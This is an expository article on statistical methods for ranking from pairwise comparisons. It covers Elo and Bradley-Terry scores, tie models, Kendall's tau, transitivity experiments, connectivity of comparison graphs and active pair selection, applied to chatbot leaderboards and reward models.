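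E is the Bradley-Terry probability on a different scale. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning, so a Bradley-Terry score gap of 1 is about 174 Elo points. If we convert the four teams' maximum-likelihood scores to Elo's scale and center them on 1500, A gets 1422, B 1507, C 1428 and D 1642. Applying Elo's rule to the 22 games would give slightly different numbers, which would depend on the order of the games and on K.

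With a fixed K, Elo ratings keep shifting with each new game, however many games came before. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) note in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that these ratings do not converge to the true scores, whereas a fit to all the data at once does, if true scores exist. This is less of a drawback for chess players, because they improve and decline, so recent games should count for more. That reason doesn't apply to a language model whose weights don't change. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Chatbot Arena started with Elo and later switched to Bradley-Terry.

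Step size may matter more than whether a rating system is called Elo or Bradley-Terry. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried four step-by-step rating systems on votes from Chatbot Arena. Elo predicted the votes less accurately than the other three, by a median of 3.6 percentage points. One of the three was a step-by-step version of Bradley-Terry. Its rule for wins and losses has the same form as Elo's, so the difference between those two probably comes mostly from their settings.

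### How precise the scores are

The curvature of L at its peak shows how precise the fitted scores are. If the peak is sharp, even slightly different scores would make the results much less probable. For two items compared n times, where one wins with probability p, the curvature is n p (1 − p), and the standard error of the score gap is

1 / √(n p (1 − p))

With 100 comparisons, the standard error of the score gap is 0.20 when p is 50% and 0.33 when p is 90%. Two standard errors either way correspond to probabilities of 40% to 60% in the first case and 82% to 95% in the second. Lopsided comparisons therefore give a more precise estimate of the probability but a less precise estimate of the score gap, because the logistic curve is flatter away from 50%. When p is 90%, reducing the standard error of the gap to 0.20 would take about 278 comparisons.

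The standard error is larger for items that never met, such as B and D. Two routes connect them, one through A and one through C. Squared standard errors add along a route, which gives 2.01 through A and 1.96 through C. The two routes combine like electrical resistors in parallel, giving 0.99. The standard error of the gap between B and D is therefore about 1.0, larger than the gap itself, 0.78. Two standard errors either way would put D's chance of beating B anywhere from 23% to 94%. Standard errors are only rough with so few games, but the prediction of 69% clearly deserves little confidence.

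The usual theory behind these errors assumes a fixed number of items and a growing number of comparisons, but large data sets often have many items with relatively few comparisons each. Fang and colleagues review proofs, most from the past few years, that the errors in the scores are still approximately normal in such data sets if the comparisons connect the items well enough.

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) uses open-source code to fit its scores and confidence intervals. It also publishes a "rank spread" for each language model, which runs from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. Simple standard errors like the ones above assume that votes are independent, but *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena data don't identify voters, some of whom may have voted many times. If those people have consistent tastes, the true uncertainty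 is larger than the formula gives.

### Ties

So far every comparison has had a winner, but Arena's visitors can also call a tie or mark both responses as bad. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* drops the "both bad" votes and counts each tie as half a win for each side, as Elo ratings do for draws in chess. This only requires adding half the number of ties to each of w_ij and w_ji. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls this treatment of ties a heuristic and prefers a model that gives ties their own probability.

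There are two standard models of this kind. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper assumed in 1967 that a judge calls a tie when the difference between two impressions is below some threshold. If the threshold is η, and θ = exp(η), then

P(i over j) = s_i / (s_i + θ s_j)

and a tie takes whatever probability is left after both possible wins. Roger Davidson proposed a different formula in 1970:

P(i over j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j + ν√(s_i s_j))

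P(tie) = ν√(s_i s_j) / (s_i + s_j + ν√(s_i s_j))

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. Davidson's model keeps the odds of i winning rather than losing at s_i to s_j, as Luce's axiom requires. Ties become rarer as the score gap grows in both models, but faster in Rao and Kupper's. If equally good items tie 20% of the time, items with a score gap of 2 tie 14% of the time under Davidson's model and 9% under Rao and Kupper's.

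The treatment of ties also changes the scores. Suppose A beats B 60 times, loses 20 times and ties 20 times. Counting ties as half-wins gives A 70 points out of 100 and a score gap of 0.85. Davidson's model gives a gap of 1.10, the same as discarding the ties. Rao and Kupper's model gives 0.90. So we can't directly compare score gaps from two leaderboards that treat ties differently, even if both use Bradley-Terry or one of its extensions.

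*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches on about 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes covering 129 chatbots. Ties made up 20.4% of the votes. Models with a single tie parameter predicted ties badly, so the researchers added parameters for each chatbot to let the tendency to tie vary from pair to pair. They report that this reduced errors in fitting ties by two orders of magnitude.

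The improvement was much smaller on votes the researchers had held back from fitting. For the Rao-Kupper model, the typical error in the number of ties per pair (giving more weight to pairs with more votes) fell from 67 to 32 with ten extra parameters per chatbot. With twenty it rose back to 66, which suggests that the larger model was fitting noise. The top chatbots' ranks were fairly stable across models, while lower ranks changed more. How a model treats ties therefore seems to matter less for finding the best chatbot than for predicting votes.

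One reason for the poor fit may be that many ties have little to do with how closely matched the chatbots are. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts from 3,000 Arena votes for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely for the easiest prompts and 35% more likely for the most objective ones, where both chatbots presumably tended to get the answer right. Skipping rating updates after ties improved the average accuracy of all four rating systems by between 0.5% and 3% in relative terms, even though the test still included ties. Skipping the same number of votes at random didn't help. For the step-by-step Bradley-Terry system, the gain was 1.1%, or about one extra correct prediction in 200 votes.

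They also found that ties were almost as common between chatbots with very different ratings as between close rivals. In the tenth of votes with the largest rating differences, ties were only 4% to 11% less likely. Davidson's model may be compatible with such a small drop. If equally good chatbots tie 35% of the time, his model predicts 32% for chatbots 200 Elo points apart, a relative drop of about 10%. Rao and Kupper's model predicts 26%, which would be harder to reconcile with these votes if the largest rating differences were around 200 points.

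## Measuring agreement and inconsistency in rankings, from Kendall's work of 1938 and 1940

A fitted model ranks the items, and we can compare that ranking with another, such as an expert's. In 1938, Maurice Kendall published a simple measure of agreement that counts the pairs two rankings put in the same order. In 1940, *On the method of paired comparisons*, by Kendall and Babington Smith, measured the inconsistency of a single judge by counting how often the judge's choices form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

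### Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

Suppose the reference order of five responses, from best to worst, is 1 2 3 4 5, and a reward model puts them in the order 2 1 3 5 4. A pair is concordant if both orders put the same item first and discordant if they don't. Five items make ten pairs. The two orders disagree only about 1 and 2 and about 4 and 5, so C = 8 pairs are concordant and D = 2 are discordant. Kendall's tau is

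τ = (C − D) / (C + D) = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

Identical orders have a tau of 1, opposite orders have −1, and a random order has 0 on average.

Pairwise accuracy is C / (C + D), or 80% here. If there are no ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant. So if the accuracy is a, the share of discordant pairs is 1 − a, and

τ = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

Accuracy and tau carry the same information, but an accuracy of 60% may sound respectable, while the equivalent tau of 0.2 makes it clearer that the order is not much better than random.

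Spearman's rho, an older measure, looks at how far each item has moved. If d_i is the difference between item i's two ranks and n is the number of items, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

Four of the five responses have moved by one place, so the sum is 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Rho and tau are on different scales, so this isn't a better result than a tau of 0.6. The two measures can also differ on which order is worse. The order 2 3 1 4 5 also has two discordant pairs, so its tau is still 0.6, but its rho falls to 0.7 because response 1 has dropped two places and squaring gives that larger move more weight.

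Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Pearson's correlation of the scores measures how close they come to a straight-line relationship, and a single extreme value can dominate it. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, added one distant point to a small, noisy data set and got a Pearson correlation of 0.99 but a Kendall's tau of 0.82.

### What tau doesn't measure

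Tau depends only on order, so a perfect tau is no evidence that the probabilities are right. Multiplying the bread responses' scores by 10, for example, would leave tau unchanged but turn A from a 2-to-1 favorite over B into a 1,024-to-1 favorite.

Every pair also counts equally toward tau, wherever it is in the order. The orders 2 1 3 4 5 and 1 2 3 5 4 both have a tau of 0.8, but someone who uses the scores to pick the best response gets the right one only from the second. The order 1 5 4 3 2 also gives the right one, although its tau is −0.2.

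With several prompts, we have to decide which pairs to count. Suppose people rate three responses to an easy prompt 9, 8 and 7, and three responses to a hard prompt 3, 2 and 1. A reward model scores the first three 7, 8 and 9 and the other three 1, 2 and 3. It reverses the order within each prompt, so the average tau within prompts is −1. But if we pool all six responses, there are also nine pairs that match a response to the easy prompt with a response to the hard one, and the model orders all nine correctly. The pooled tau is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2.

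Conversely, a model might order the responses to each prompt perfectly but give all the responses to the hard prompt higher scores. Its average tau within prompts would be 1, but its pooled tau would be −0.2. Comparisons within prompts don't determine how scores for different prompts relate, so pooling would penalize a Bradley-Terry reward model for something absent from its training data. Averaging tau within prompts seems fairer for most purposes.

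### Ties and machine translation

A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant. Kendall's original measure, now called tau-a, divides C − D by the number of all pairs, including ties, so it can't reach 1 if the reference has ties. In 1945 he proposed a correction called tau-b:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m))

T_h is the number of pairs tied only in the human scores, and T_m is the number tied only in the model's scores.

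Deutsch and colleagues use an example to show that this correction doesn't reward a program for getting ties right. Human raters give six translations scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One program scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it makes a single mistake in 15 pairs. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it gives different scores to the translations in all six pairs that the raters tied. The last column of this table counts a pair as correct if the program and the raters put it in the same order or both score it as a tie.

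| Program | Tau-a | Tau-b | Accuracy including ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the human scores | 0.60 | 1.00 | 100% |
| One pair reversed | 0.47 | 0.78 | 93% |
| Six invented differences | 0.60 | 0.77 | 60% |

Tau-a can't tell the third program from a perfect one, and tau-b puts the second and third almost level.

Such ties are common in machine translation. The Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a regular contest for programs that score translations, and its human raters now score each translation by the errors they find. In the 2022 English-to-German data, the raters' scores tied for 53% of pairs of translations of the same sentence, usually because neither translation had any errors. Among the programs, Metric-X gave equal scores to 0.7% of pairs, while GPT-4, prompted for a score, did so for 70%.

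The ranking of the programs therefore depended on how ties were treated. Out of 18 entries, GPT-4 came first under tau-b but fifteenth under an older WMT variant that counted a program's ties as mistakes whenever the raters had a preference. Under that variant, breaking ties at random for a program called MaTESe would have raised its tau from −0.46 to about 0.15.

Tau-b has a loophole too. If a program gives every translation of a sentence the same score, the denominator is zero, and in practice the sentence drops out of the average. A program could exploit this by rounding its scores until the hardest sentences dropped out. MaTESe beat Metric-X on tau-b by 0.281 to 0.270, but its average covered only 773 sentences, against 1,133 for Metric-X. On those 773 sentences, Metric-X scored 0.296.

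Deutsch and colleagues recommend accuracy including ties, which is always defined. Alone, it would be unfair to programs that rarely give two translations exactly the same score, so they add tie calibration. They treat two translations as tied if their scores differ by less than some threshold, try every threshold, and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy. This threshold resembles the one in Rao and Kupper's model of ties, but without the noise. Metric-X came first on this measure and GPT-4 came sixth.

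Metric-X got an accuracy of 60.5%, but calling every pair a tie would have got 53.4%. The threshold also comes from the same data as the test, so it may not carry over to other data. For one program, using the threshold from another year changed the accuracy for English to German by only about 2% in relative terms. For Chinese to English, the other year's threshold worked badly, perhaps because ties had gone from 23% of pairs in 2021 to 41% in 2022. The tied pairs also needn't form a consistent order. With a threshold of 1.5, a score of 2 ties with both 1 and 3, but 1 and 3 don't tie.

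### Circular triads

Tau compares two orders, but one judge's choices may not form an order. Suppose a judge compares every pair of five responses once. A beats all the others, B beats C and D, C beats D and E, D beats E, and E beats B. The win totals are 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. These choices contain two circular triads, which are sets of three items where each beats one of the others. In one, B beats C, C beats E and E beats B. In the other, B beats D, D beats E and E beats B.

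We can find this number from the win totals alone. If three items don't form a circle, exactly one of them beats the other two. An item with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples, one for each pair of items that it beat. Subtracting these from the total number of triples leaves the circular ones. Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, gives the formula for n items in this form:

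d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w_i(w_i − 1)/2

For the five responses, d = 10 − (6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 2.

Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence compares d with the largest number of circular triads possible, which is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. Five items can have at most 5, so

ζ = 1 − d / d_max = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6

This judge may not be very consistent, because someone who tossed a coin for every pair of five items would get a coefficient of 0.6 or higher 47% of the time. With coin tosses, a quarter of all triples are circular on average, and the average coefficient for an odd number of items n is 3/(n + 1). That is 0.5 for five items but only 0.1 for 29, so a coefficient of 0.6 would be much stronger evidence of consistency in a longer list.

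Real judges are usually far more consistent than coin tosses, which would make 25% of triads intransitive on average. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, people compared statements about their motives, and 8% of 2,223 triads were intransitive. When the same people ordered age, height and weight, which certainly have an order, the rate was still 2.6%. They could also answer "equally", so the 25% is only a rough comparison.

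The number of circular triads is a poor guide to how far a judge is from having a consistent order. Both circular triads in the example come from the choice of E over B, and reversing that choice gives a perfect order from A to E. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives a more extreme case. Someone compares the whole numbers from 0 to 101 and always prefers the larger one, with a single exception. There is one circular triad if the exception is preferring 0 to 2, but there are 100 if it is preferring 0 to 101.

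### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

A circle in a single round of comparisons may be only noise, as in the bread example. To find out, we need to repeat each comparison many times and define transitivity in terms of probabilities.

Weak stochastic transitivity is the mildest condition. If a judge chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, the judge must also choose A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires the probability of choosing A over C to be at least as large as the larger of the other two probabilities.

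Bradley-Terry implies the strong condition, because the score gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps. But judges could easily satisfy the weak condition and break the strong one. An earlier example was the judge who nearly always prefers a corrected paragraph to the same paragraph with a spelling error, but is torn between paragraphs and a bulleted list. Suppose this judge chooses the corrected paragraph over the list 55% of the time and the uncorrected one over the list 52% of the time. These choices satisfy weak transitivity, which only requires the corrected paragraph to beat the list at least half the time, but strong transitivity would require it to win nearly every time, because it nearly always beats the uncorrected one.

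*Boundedly rational expected utility theory* describes Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo's equivalent form of the strong condition. If A does better than B against one rival, A must do at least as well as B against every other rival. This is close to what people usually mean by calling one item simply better than another.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce violations of the weak condition. He used five gambles:

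| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook the small difference in chances between neighboring gambles and take the bigger prize. The difference in chances between a and e is much easier to see, so the same people might choose e over a for its better chance of winning, and their choices would then form a cycle.

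Eighteen Harvard students took part in a preliminary session, and Tversky invited back the eight whose choices fitted this pattern. They came once a week for five weeks and compared each of the ten pairs 20 times in all, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%. Under Bradley-Terry these odds multiply, so the participant should have chosen a over e more than 99% of the time, but did so 15% of the time.

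Tversky chose both the gambles and the people to test whether reliable cycles could occur at all, so these results don't show that cycles are common. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed the pattern with these gambles, but only six did when he doubled the steps between the chances of winning.

A second experiment used imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky told students that intellectual ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. He selected 15 of 36 students and built sets of five applicants around the point where each student seemed to start taking differences in ability seriously. About 31% of triples were intransitive, compared with the 20% expected from noise alone if weak transitivity held. He interviewed the students afterwards and found that none had noticed their intransitive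 choices, and a few asked to see the record.

A judge who gives each option a total score and compares the totals will always have transitive preferences. A judge might instead compare the options feature by feature and add up the advantages. Tversky also proved that, with three or more features, this second method guarantees transitivity only if every advantage counts in direct proportion to its size. If small differences count for less than their share, some set of options will produce a cycle. A reward model uses the first method, since it scores each response separately, but people comparing two responses side by side may well use the second.

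### Cycles or changes of mind?

Tversky used the ordinary chi-square test, which doesn't work for a hypothesis made of inequalities, such as "at least half the time". Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that with the right test, only one of his violations was significant. Even so, Regenwetter and colleagues found 110 later studies that still reported Tversky's result as a demonstration of intransitive or otherwise irrational choice.

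They also question whether a cycle in someone's choice probabilities shows that the person's preferences are cyclic. Suppose a person ranks three options in the order ABC a third of the time, BCA a third of the time, and CAB the rest of the time. The ranking is transitive at every moment, but the person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A with probability two thirds each.

Changes of mind like these can't explain every pattern. C can rank above A only if B ranks above A or C ranks above B. If the person chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, each of those two things happens 10% of the time, so C can beat A at most 20% of the time. In general,

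P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

This is called the triangle inequality. If it holds along the whole chain of gambles, Tversky's first participant should have chosen e over a at most 75% of the time. The participant did so 85% of the time, or in 17 choices out of 20 rather than the 15 allowed, and chance could easily explain the difference. Six of Tversky's eight participants broke the inequality somewhere, but only one did so significantly.

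Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the gamble experiment with 18 students, without preselecting them. They updated the prizes for inflation and added two more sets of gambles, one with prizes such as coffees and movie rentals. Two of the 54 sets of results violated the triangle inequality significantly, both from the same student. With a 5% error rate, we would expect two or three by chance.

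This seems a convincing reply to the claim that Tversky's data prove people have cyclic preferences, but it doesn't prove that they never do. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture including cyclic preferences might fit the same choices. The distinction doesn't matter for a Bradley-Terry fit, because no set of scores can match a cycle in the long-run choice probabilities, whatever its cause.

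Later researchers have looked for cycles that neither noise nor changes of mind could explain. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) use response times to find them. People usually decide quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when they are close to indifferent, so choices that go against someone's underlying preference tend to be slow. If someone chooses x more often than y within every time limit, such as one second or two, they conclude that the person prefers x. Their proof allows noise of any shape, provided that it averages to zero and that stronger preferences give faster answers.

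They applied this to two earlier experiments with lotteries, with 60 and 30 participants. Among the possible cycles where the method could determine every preference, an average of 19% per person were real in the first experiment and 14% in the second. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that this settles the debate. That claim is probably too strong, because the proof is about exact probabilities and the participants in the second experiment answered each question only 20 times. One of their example cycles includes a choice that the participant made 60% of the time, and a fair coin would come up heads at least that often in a quarter of all sets of 20 tosses.

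Other evidence comes from options designed to cause cycles. Suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes: $2, $4 or $9 in the first, $1, $6 or $8 in the second, and $3, $5 or $7 in the third. The first pays more than the second five times in nine, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle, and it's hard to call that a mistake. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries on this principle and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choices. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Michael Birnbaum has replied that a combination of changing preferences and errors could also account for those choices.

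*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports violations of transitivity even under the kind of analysis that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. Across three experiments, people were much more likely to have transitive preferences when the display made it easy to judge each option as a whole. This fits Tversky's explanation and suggests that the layout of a comparison task could affect how well a single score describes the answers.

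Lasting cycles therefore seem possible but uncommon, and researchers have mostly found them by designing options to produce them. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review by Rieskamp and colleagues, which found little evidence against weak stochastic transitivity but plenty against strong stochastic transitivity. Bradley-Terry requires the strong version, so it can give the wrong probabilities even for a judge whose preferences never form a cycle.

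## Too few comparisons, from Ford's condition to 2026

Even if judges follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, there may be too few comparisons to fit it. In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford gave a condition for a fit to exist. No matter how we split the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other.

Newman states the condition in terms of a network, with an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. A fit exists only if every item can be reached from every other by following the arrows. The four teams in the earlier example meet the condition because A beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat A. This loop includes all four teams, so however they are split into two groups, each group has a team that beat one in the other.

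### Infinite scores

Suppose an item of strength s wins all three of its comparisons, each against an average item with a strength of 1. The probability of this result is (s / (s + 1))³, which is 12.5% for s = 1, 73% for s = 9 and 97% for s = 99. The probability keeps rising with s, so maximum likelihood gives the item an infinite score. An item that loses every comparison gets a strength of zero, which is a score of minus infinity.

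The condition can also fail when every item has both won and lost. Suppose A and B have each beaten the other once, and so have C and D. In the only other comparison, B beats C. Neither C nor D has beaten A or B, so the best-fitting gap between the two groups is infinite. Without the comparison between B and C, the gap would be undetermined, because every gap would fit equally well.

A judge who is too consistent causes the same problem. If they compare every pair once and their answers form a perfect order, the top item never loses, so no fit exists.

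Infinite scores are common when each item has few comparisons. An average item compared with other average items wins or loses all five of its comparisons about 6% of the time. With ten comparisons, this falls to 0.2%. But an item that wins 90% of the time has a 35% chance of winning all ten, so the best items are most likely to get an infinite score.

One solution is to remove the items that cause the problem. Newman dropped three of 66 vervet monkeys from a study of dominance, and a small number of chess players and photographs from other data sets. This is reasonable for testing an algorithm, but it would be a poor way to pick a winner, since the removed items may include the winner.

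### One fictitious win and one fictitious loss

Newman's other solution is to start from a prior, an assumption about the scores made before seeing any results. He assumes that an item's probability p of beating an average item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The scores then follow a logistic distribution, whose density is p(1 − p). This is also the probability of winning one game against an average item and losing another. John Whelan had pointed out that we can therefore apply the prior by giving each item one fictitious win and one fictitious loss against an average item, then fitting the model as usual.

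For the item that won three out of three against average items, the quantity to maximize is now p³ × p(1 − p) = p⁴(1 − p). The maximum is at p = 4/5, so the item gets a strength of 4 and a score of 1.39. The table gives other records, again assuming every opponent is average.

| Wins | Strength without the fictitious games | Strength with them | Probability of beating an average item |
|---|---|---|---|
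| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 3 of 3 | infinite | 4 | 80% |
| 30 of 30 | infinite | 31 | 97% |
| 20 of 30 | 2 | 1.91 | 66% |
| 79 of 100 | 3.76 | 3.64 | 78% |

The fictitious games give every item a win and a loss against an average item, so Ford's condition always holds. They strongly affect the estimated score of an item with three comparisons but barely change the score of one with a hundred.

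But they don't make a score based on only a few comparisons reliable. A leaderboard that sorts by score alone would rank the item that won three out of three above the one that won 79 out of 100. Within two standard errors, the first item's chance of beating an average item ranges from 30% to 97%, and the second's from 69% to 85%.

The prior also slows the fit. On Newman's simulated tournaments, his iteration took 185 rounds with the prior and 12 without it. This is probably because the fictitious games fix the overall level of the scores only loosely, so all the scores drift together before they settle.

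Other priors work in a similar way. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) use a normal distribution and estimate its width from the data. They cite four requirements for a sensible prior: it should treat all items alike, treat winning and losing alike, have a total probability of one, and stay the same for the remaining items when one is removed. Independent normal distributions meet all four, as does a family that includes Newman's logistic, but some well-known alternatives don't.

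### Why the layout matters

Suppose we have ten items of about equal quality and can make 90 comparisons. We could arrange the items in a chain and compare each neighboring pair ten times, or we could compare all 45 pairs twice. In the chain, the first and last items are connected only through nine links, and each link adds error. The standard error of the score gap between them is 1.90. If we compare every pair twice, it is 0.63 for any two items. Reducing the error between the ends of the chain to 0.63 would take nine times as many comparisons.

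The Fiedler value measures how well connected the comparison graph is at its weakest point. It is zero if the graph is in separate pieces, small if only a few links connect large parts of it, and large if many routes connect any two parts.

The Fiedler value is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix. In this square table, each diagonal entry is an item's total number of comparisons, and the entry in row i, column j is minus the number of comparisons between items i and j. Multiplying certain lists of numbers by a matrix only rescales them, and the eigenvalues are the scaling factors. The smallest eigenvalue of a Laplacian is always zero, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the gaps between scores.

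It is also the smallest value that

Σ n_ij (d_i − d_j)²

can take when the changes d_i add up to zero and their squares add up to one. As before, n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j. Apart from the win probabilities, this is the curvature of the log-likelihood, so a low Fiedler value means that we could change the scores in some pattern and the fit would hardly get worse. In a chain, that pattern is a gradual slope from one end to the other.

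| Layout of 90 comparisons among ten items | Comparisons per linked pair | Fiedler value | Standard error for the worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 10 | 0.98 | 1.90 |
| Ring | 9 | 3.4 | 1.05 |
| One item compared with each of the others | 10 | 10 | 0.89 |
| Every pair | 2 | 20 | 0.63 |

The difference between comparing items in a chain and comparing random pairs grows with the number of items. With 1,000 items and about 18 comparisons for each, the estimated gap between the ends of a chain has a standard error of 21, which makes the estimate meaningless. With random pairs, the standard error is about 0.7 for a typical pair, even though fewer than 2% of all possible pairs are compared.

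A high Fiedler value doesn't guarantee a finite fit, because it doesn't depend on which item won each comparison. An item can be compared with every other item many times and never lose.

### Score gaps and connectivity in preference data

Preference data for language models fall far short of these standards because most responses take part in only one comparison. The graph therefore consists of thousands of separate pairs, each with one unbeaten response. A reward model gets around this by scoring every response with the same network, so a comparison on one prompt affects scores on others.

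Pukdee and colleagues extend connectivity to this case. For any two reward functions that the network could represent, they measure how much the two disagree about score gaps on the training pairs, and divide by how much the difference between them varies across test responses to the same prompt. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. If it is close to zero, two reward functions could agree on nearly all the training comparisons and still disagree on the test responses. For a simple table of scores, this measure is equivalent to the Fiedler value.

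Their argument about accuracy starts from a simple fact. If the error in an estimated score gap is smaller than the true gap, the model still puts the two responses in the right order. Now pick any threshold k. The model's accuracy is at least

(share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k) − (a constant × complexity) / (k² × connectivity)

The complexity term falls as the number of comparisons grows and rises with the flexibility of the network. The number of comparisons needed depends on how far apart the responses are and how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, so actual accuracy may be much higher.

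In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues kept the order of the true scores but spaced them evenly, which made the smallest gaps larger. This raised accuracy, mostly when there were few comparisons. They also varied how the losing responses were chosen. Choosing mostly very bad or mostly very good ones lowered connectivity. Low connectivity reliably came with low accuracy, but increasing connectivity helped only when the score gaps were already large enough.

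They then tried four real data sets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize safety, SHP comes from Reddit votes, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They trained a reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each data set, using a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model, and tested all four reward models on UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
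|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs both large score gaps and high connectivity. Neither alone can explain the results, because SHP has the smallest gaps but the second-highest accuracy, and the highest connectivity but lower accuracy than UltraFeedback.

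This seems plausible, but with only four data sets, many pairs of factors would fit. HH-RLHF has larger gaps than PKU-SafeRLHF and almost four times the connectivity, yet its accuracy is slightly lower, although that difference could be chance. The gaps are also the ones the models learned, since the true gaps are unknown. Another reward model, not people, supplied the correct answers for the test, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model.

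### Choosing the next pair

If only a few comparisons can be collected, it makes sense to use early results to choose later pairs. Comparisons between closely matched items give the most precise estimates of score gaps, so active methods tend to pair items that seem close, as a chess tournament does with players.

This conflicts somewhat with connectivity. If we compare only close neighbors, the comparisons form something like a chain, which is good for ranking but bad for measuring the distance from top to bottom. That is a bigger problem for training a policy than for picking the best of several responses.

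**Swiss-style rounds.** In a Swiss-system chess tournament, each round pairs players who have similar results so far and haven't met. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to rank a language model's attempts at fixing software bugs. The same model compares attempts that all failed the tests and judges which made more progress. For eight attempts, five rounds of four comparisons make 20, which is 29% fewer than the 28 needed to compare every pair. The reduction is 20% for five attempts and zero for six, because five rounds with six attempts cover all 15 pairs.

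These figures count comparisons and don't measure how much accuracy the missing ones would have added. By the same formula, 64 attempts would need 256 comparisons instead of 2,016, so the method looks more useful for larger groups. An attempt may well be unbeaten after a few rounds, but Wu and colleagues add a penalty on large scores, which keeps the scores finite in the same way as a normal prior.

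The rankings were at least good enough to be useful. Adding a small bonus for the better failed attempts raised the share of problems solved by a 14-billion-parameter model from 31.0% to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Random bonuses of the same size gave 30.9%.

A Bayesian fit gives a probability distribution for each score, which makes it easier to work out what another comparison would add. Jayasinghe and colleagues simulated between 5 and 25 items, with 5 to 30 comparisons per item, and tested six ways of choosing pairs. Two chose pairs at random, one of them without repeats. A third chose the pair whose winner was hardest to predict. The other three calculated how each possible result of the next comparison would change the ranking, the uncertainty about the ranks, or the separation between the scores.

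Picking the least predictable pair gave the most accurate rankings when the judges were fairly reliable. With the noisiest judges, choosing pairs by looking ahead at the separation between scores did better, perhaps because an unpredictable result there often just means a noisy judge. The differences were small. With ten items and 100 comparisons, both methods typically misordered two of the 45 pairs at moderate noise. At the highest noise level, the first method typically misordered four pairs and the second three.

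The highest noise level may be the relevant one for language models. At that level, by a rough calculation, the simulated judges picked the better of two randomly chosen items about 81% of the time, close to the roughly 80% implied by people's repeat judgments of chatbot responses. At moderate noise, they picked the better item about 90% of the time.

Jayasinghe and colleagues also replaced some judgments with coin tosses. At moderate noise, 70 real judgments and 30 coin tosses gave the same typical accuracy as 100 real judgments, which is evidence that the last 30 judgments added little. The researchers suggest that using coin tosses could save human effort, but it would be simpler to collect 70 judgments and stop, because coin tosses contain no information about the items. At the highest noise level, the separation method met its target of at most 10% of pairs in the wrong order only when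 no judgments were replaced.

Active selection can also make a ranking look more reliable than it is. Tom Bramley warned of this in adaptive pairing for school assessment, where teachers compare essays in pairs. If an essay wins its first few comparisons by luck, the system mostly matches it with other early winners, so it is compared less often with weaker essays that might have exposed the mistake. In the simulations with 15 items and 450 comparisons, always choosing the least predictable pair covered only 49% of the possible pairs. Choosing a fifth of the pairs at random seems a good safeguard, since it raised coverage to 72% without noticeably harming the ranking.

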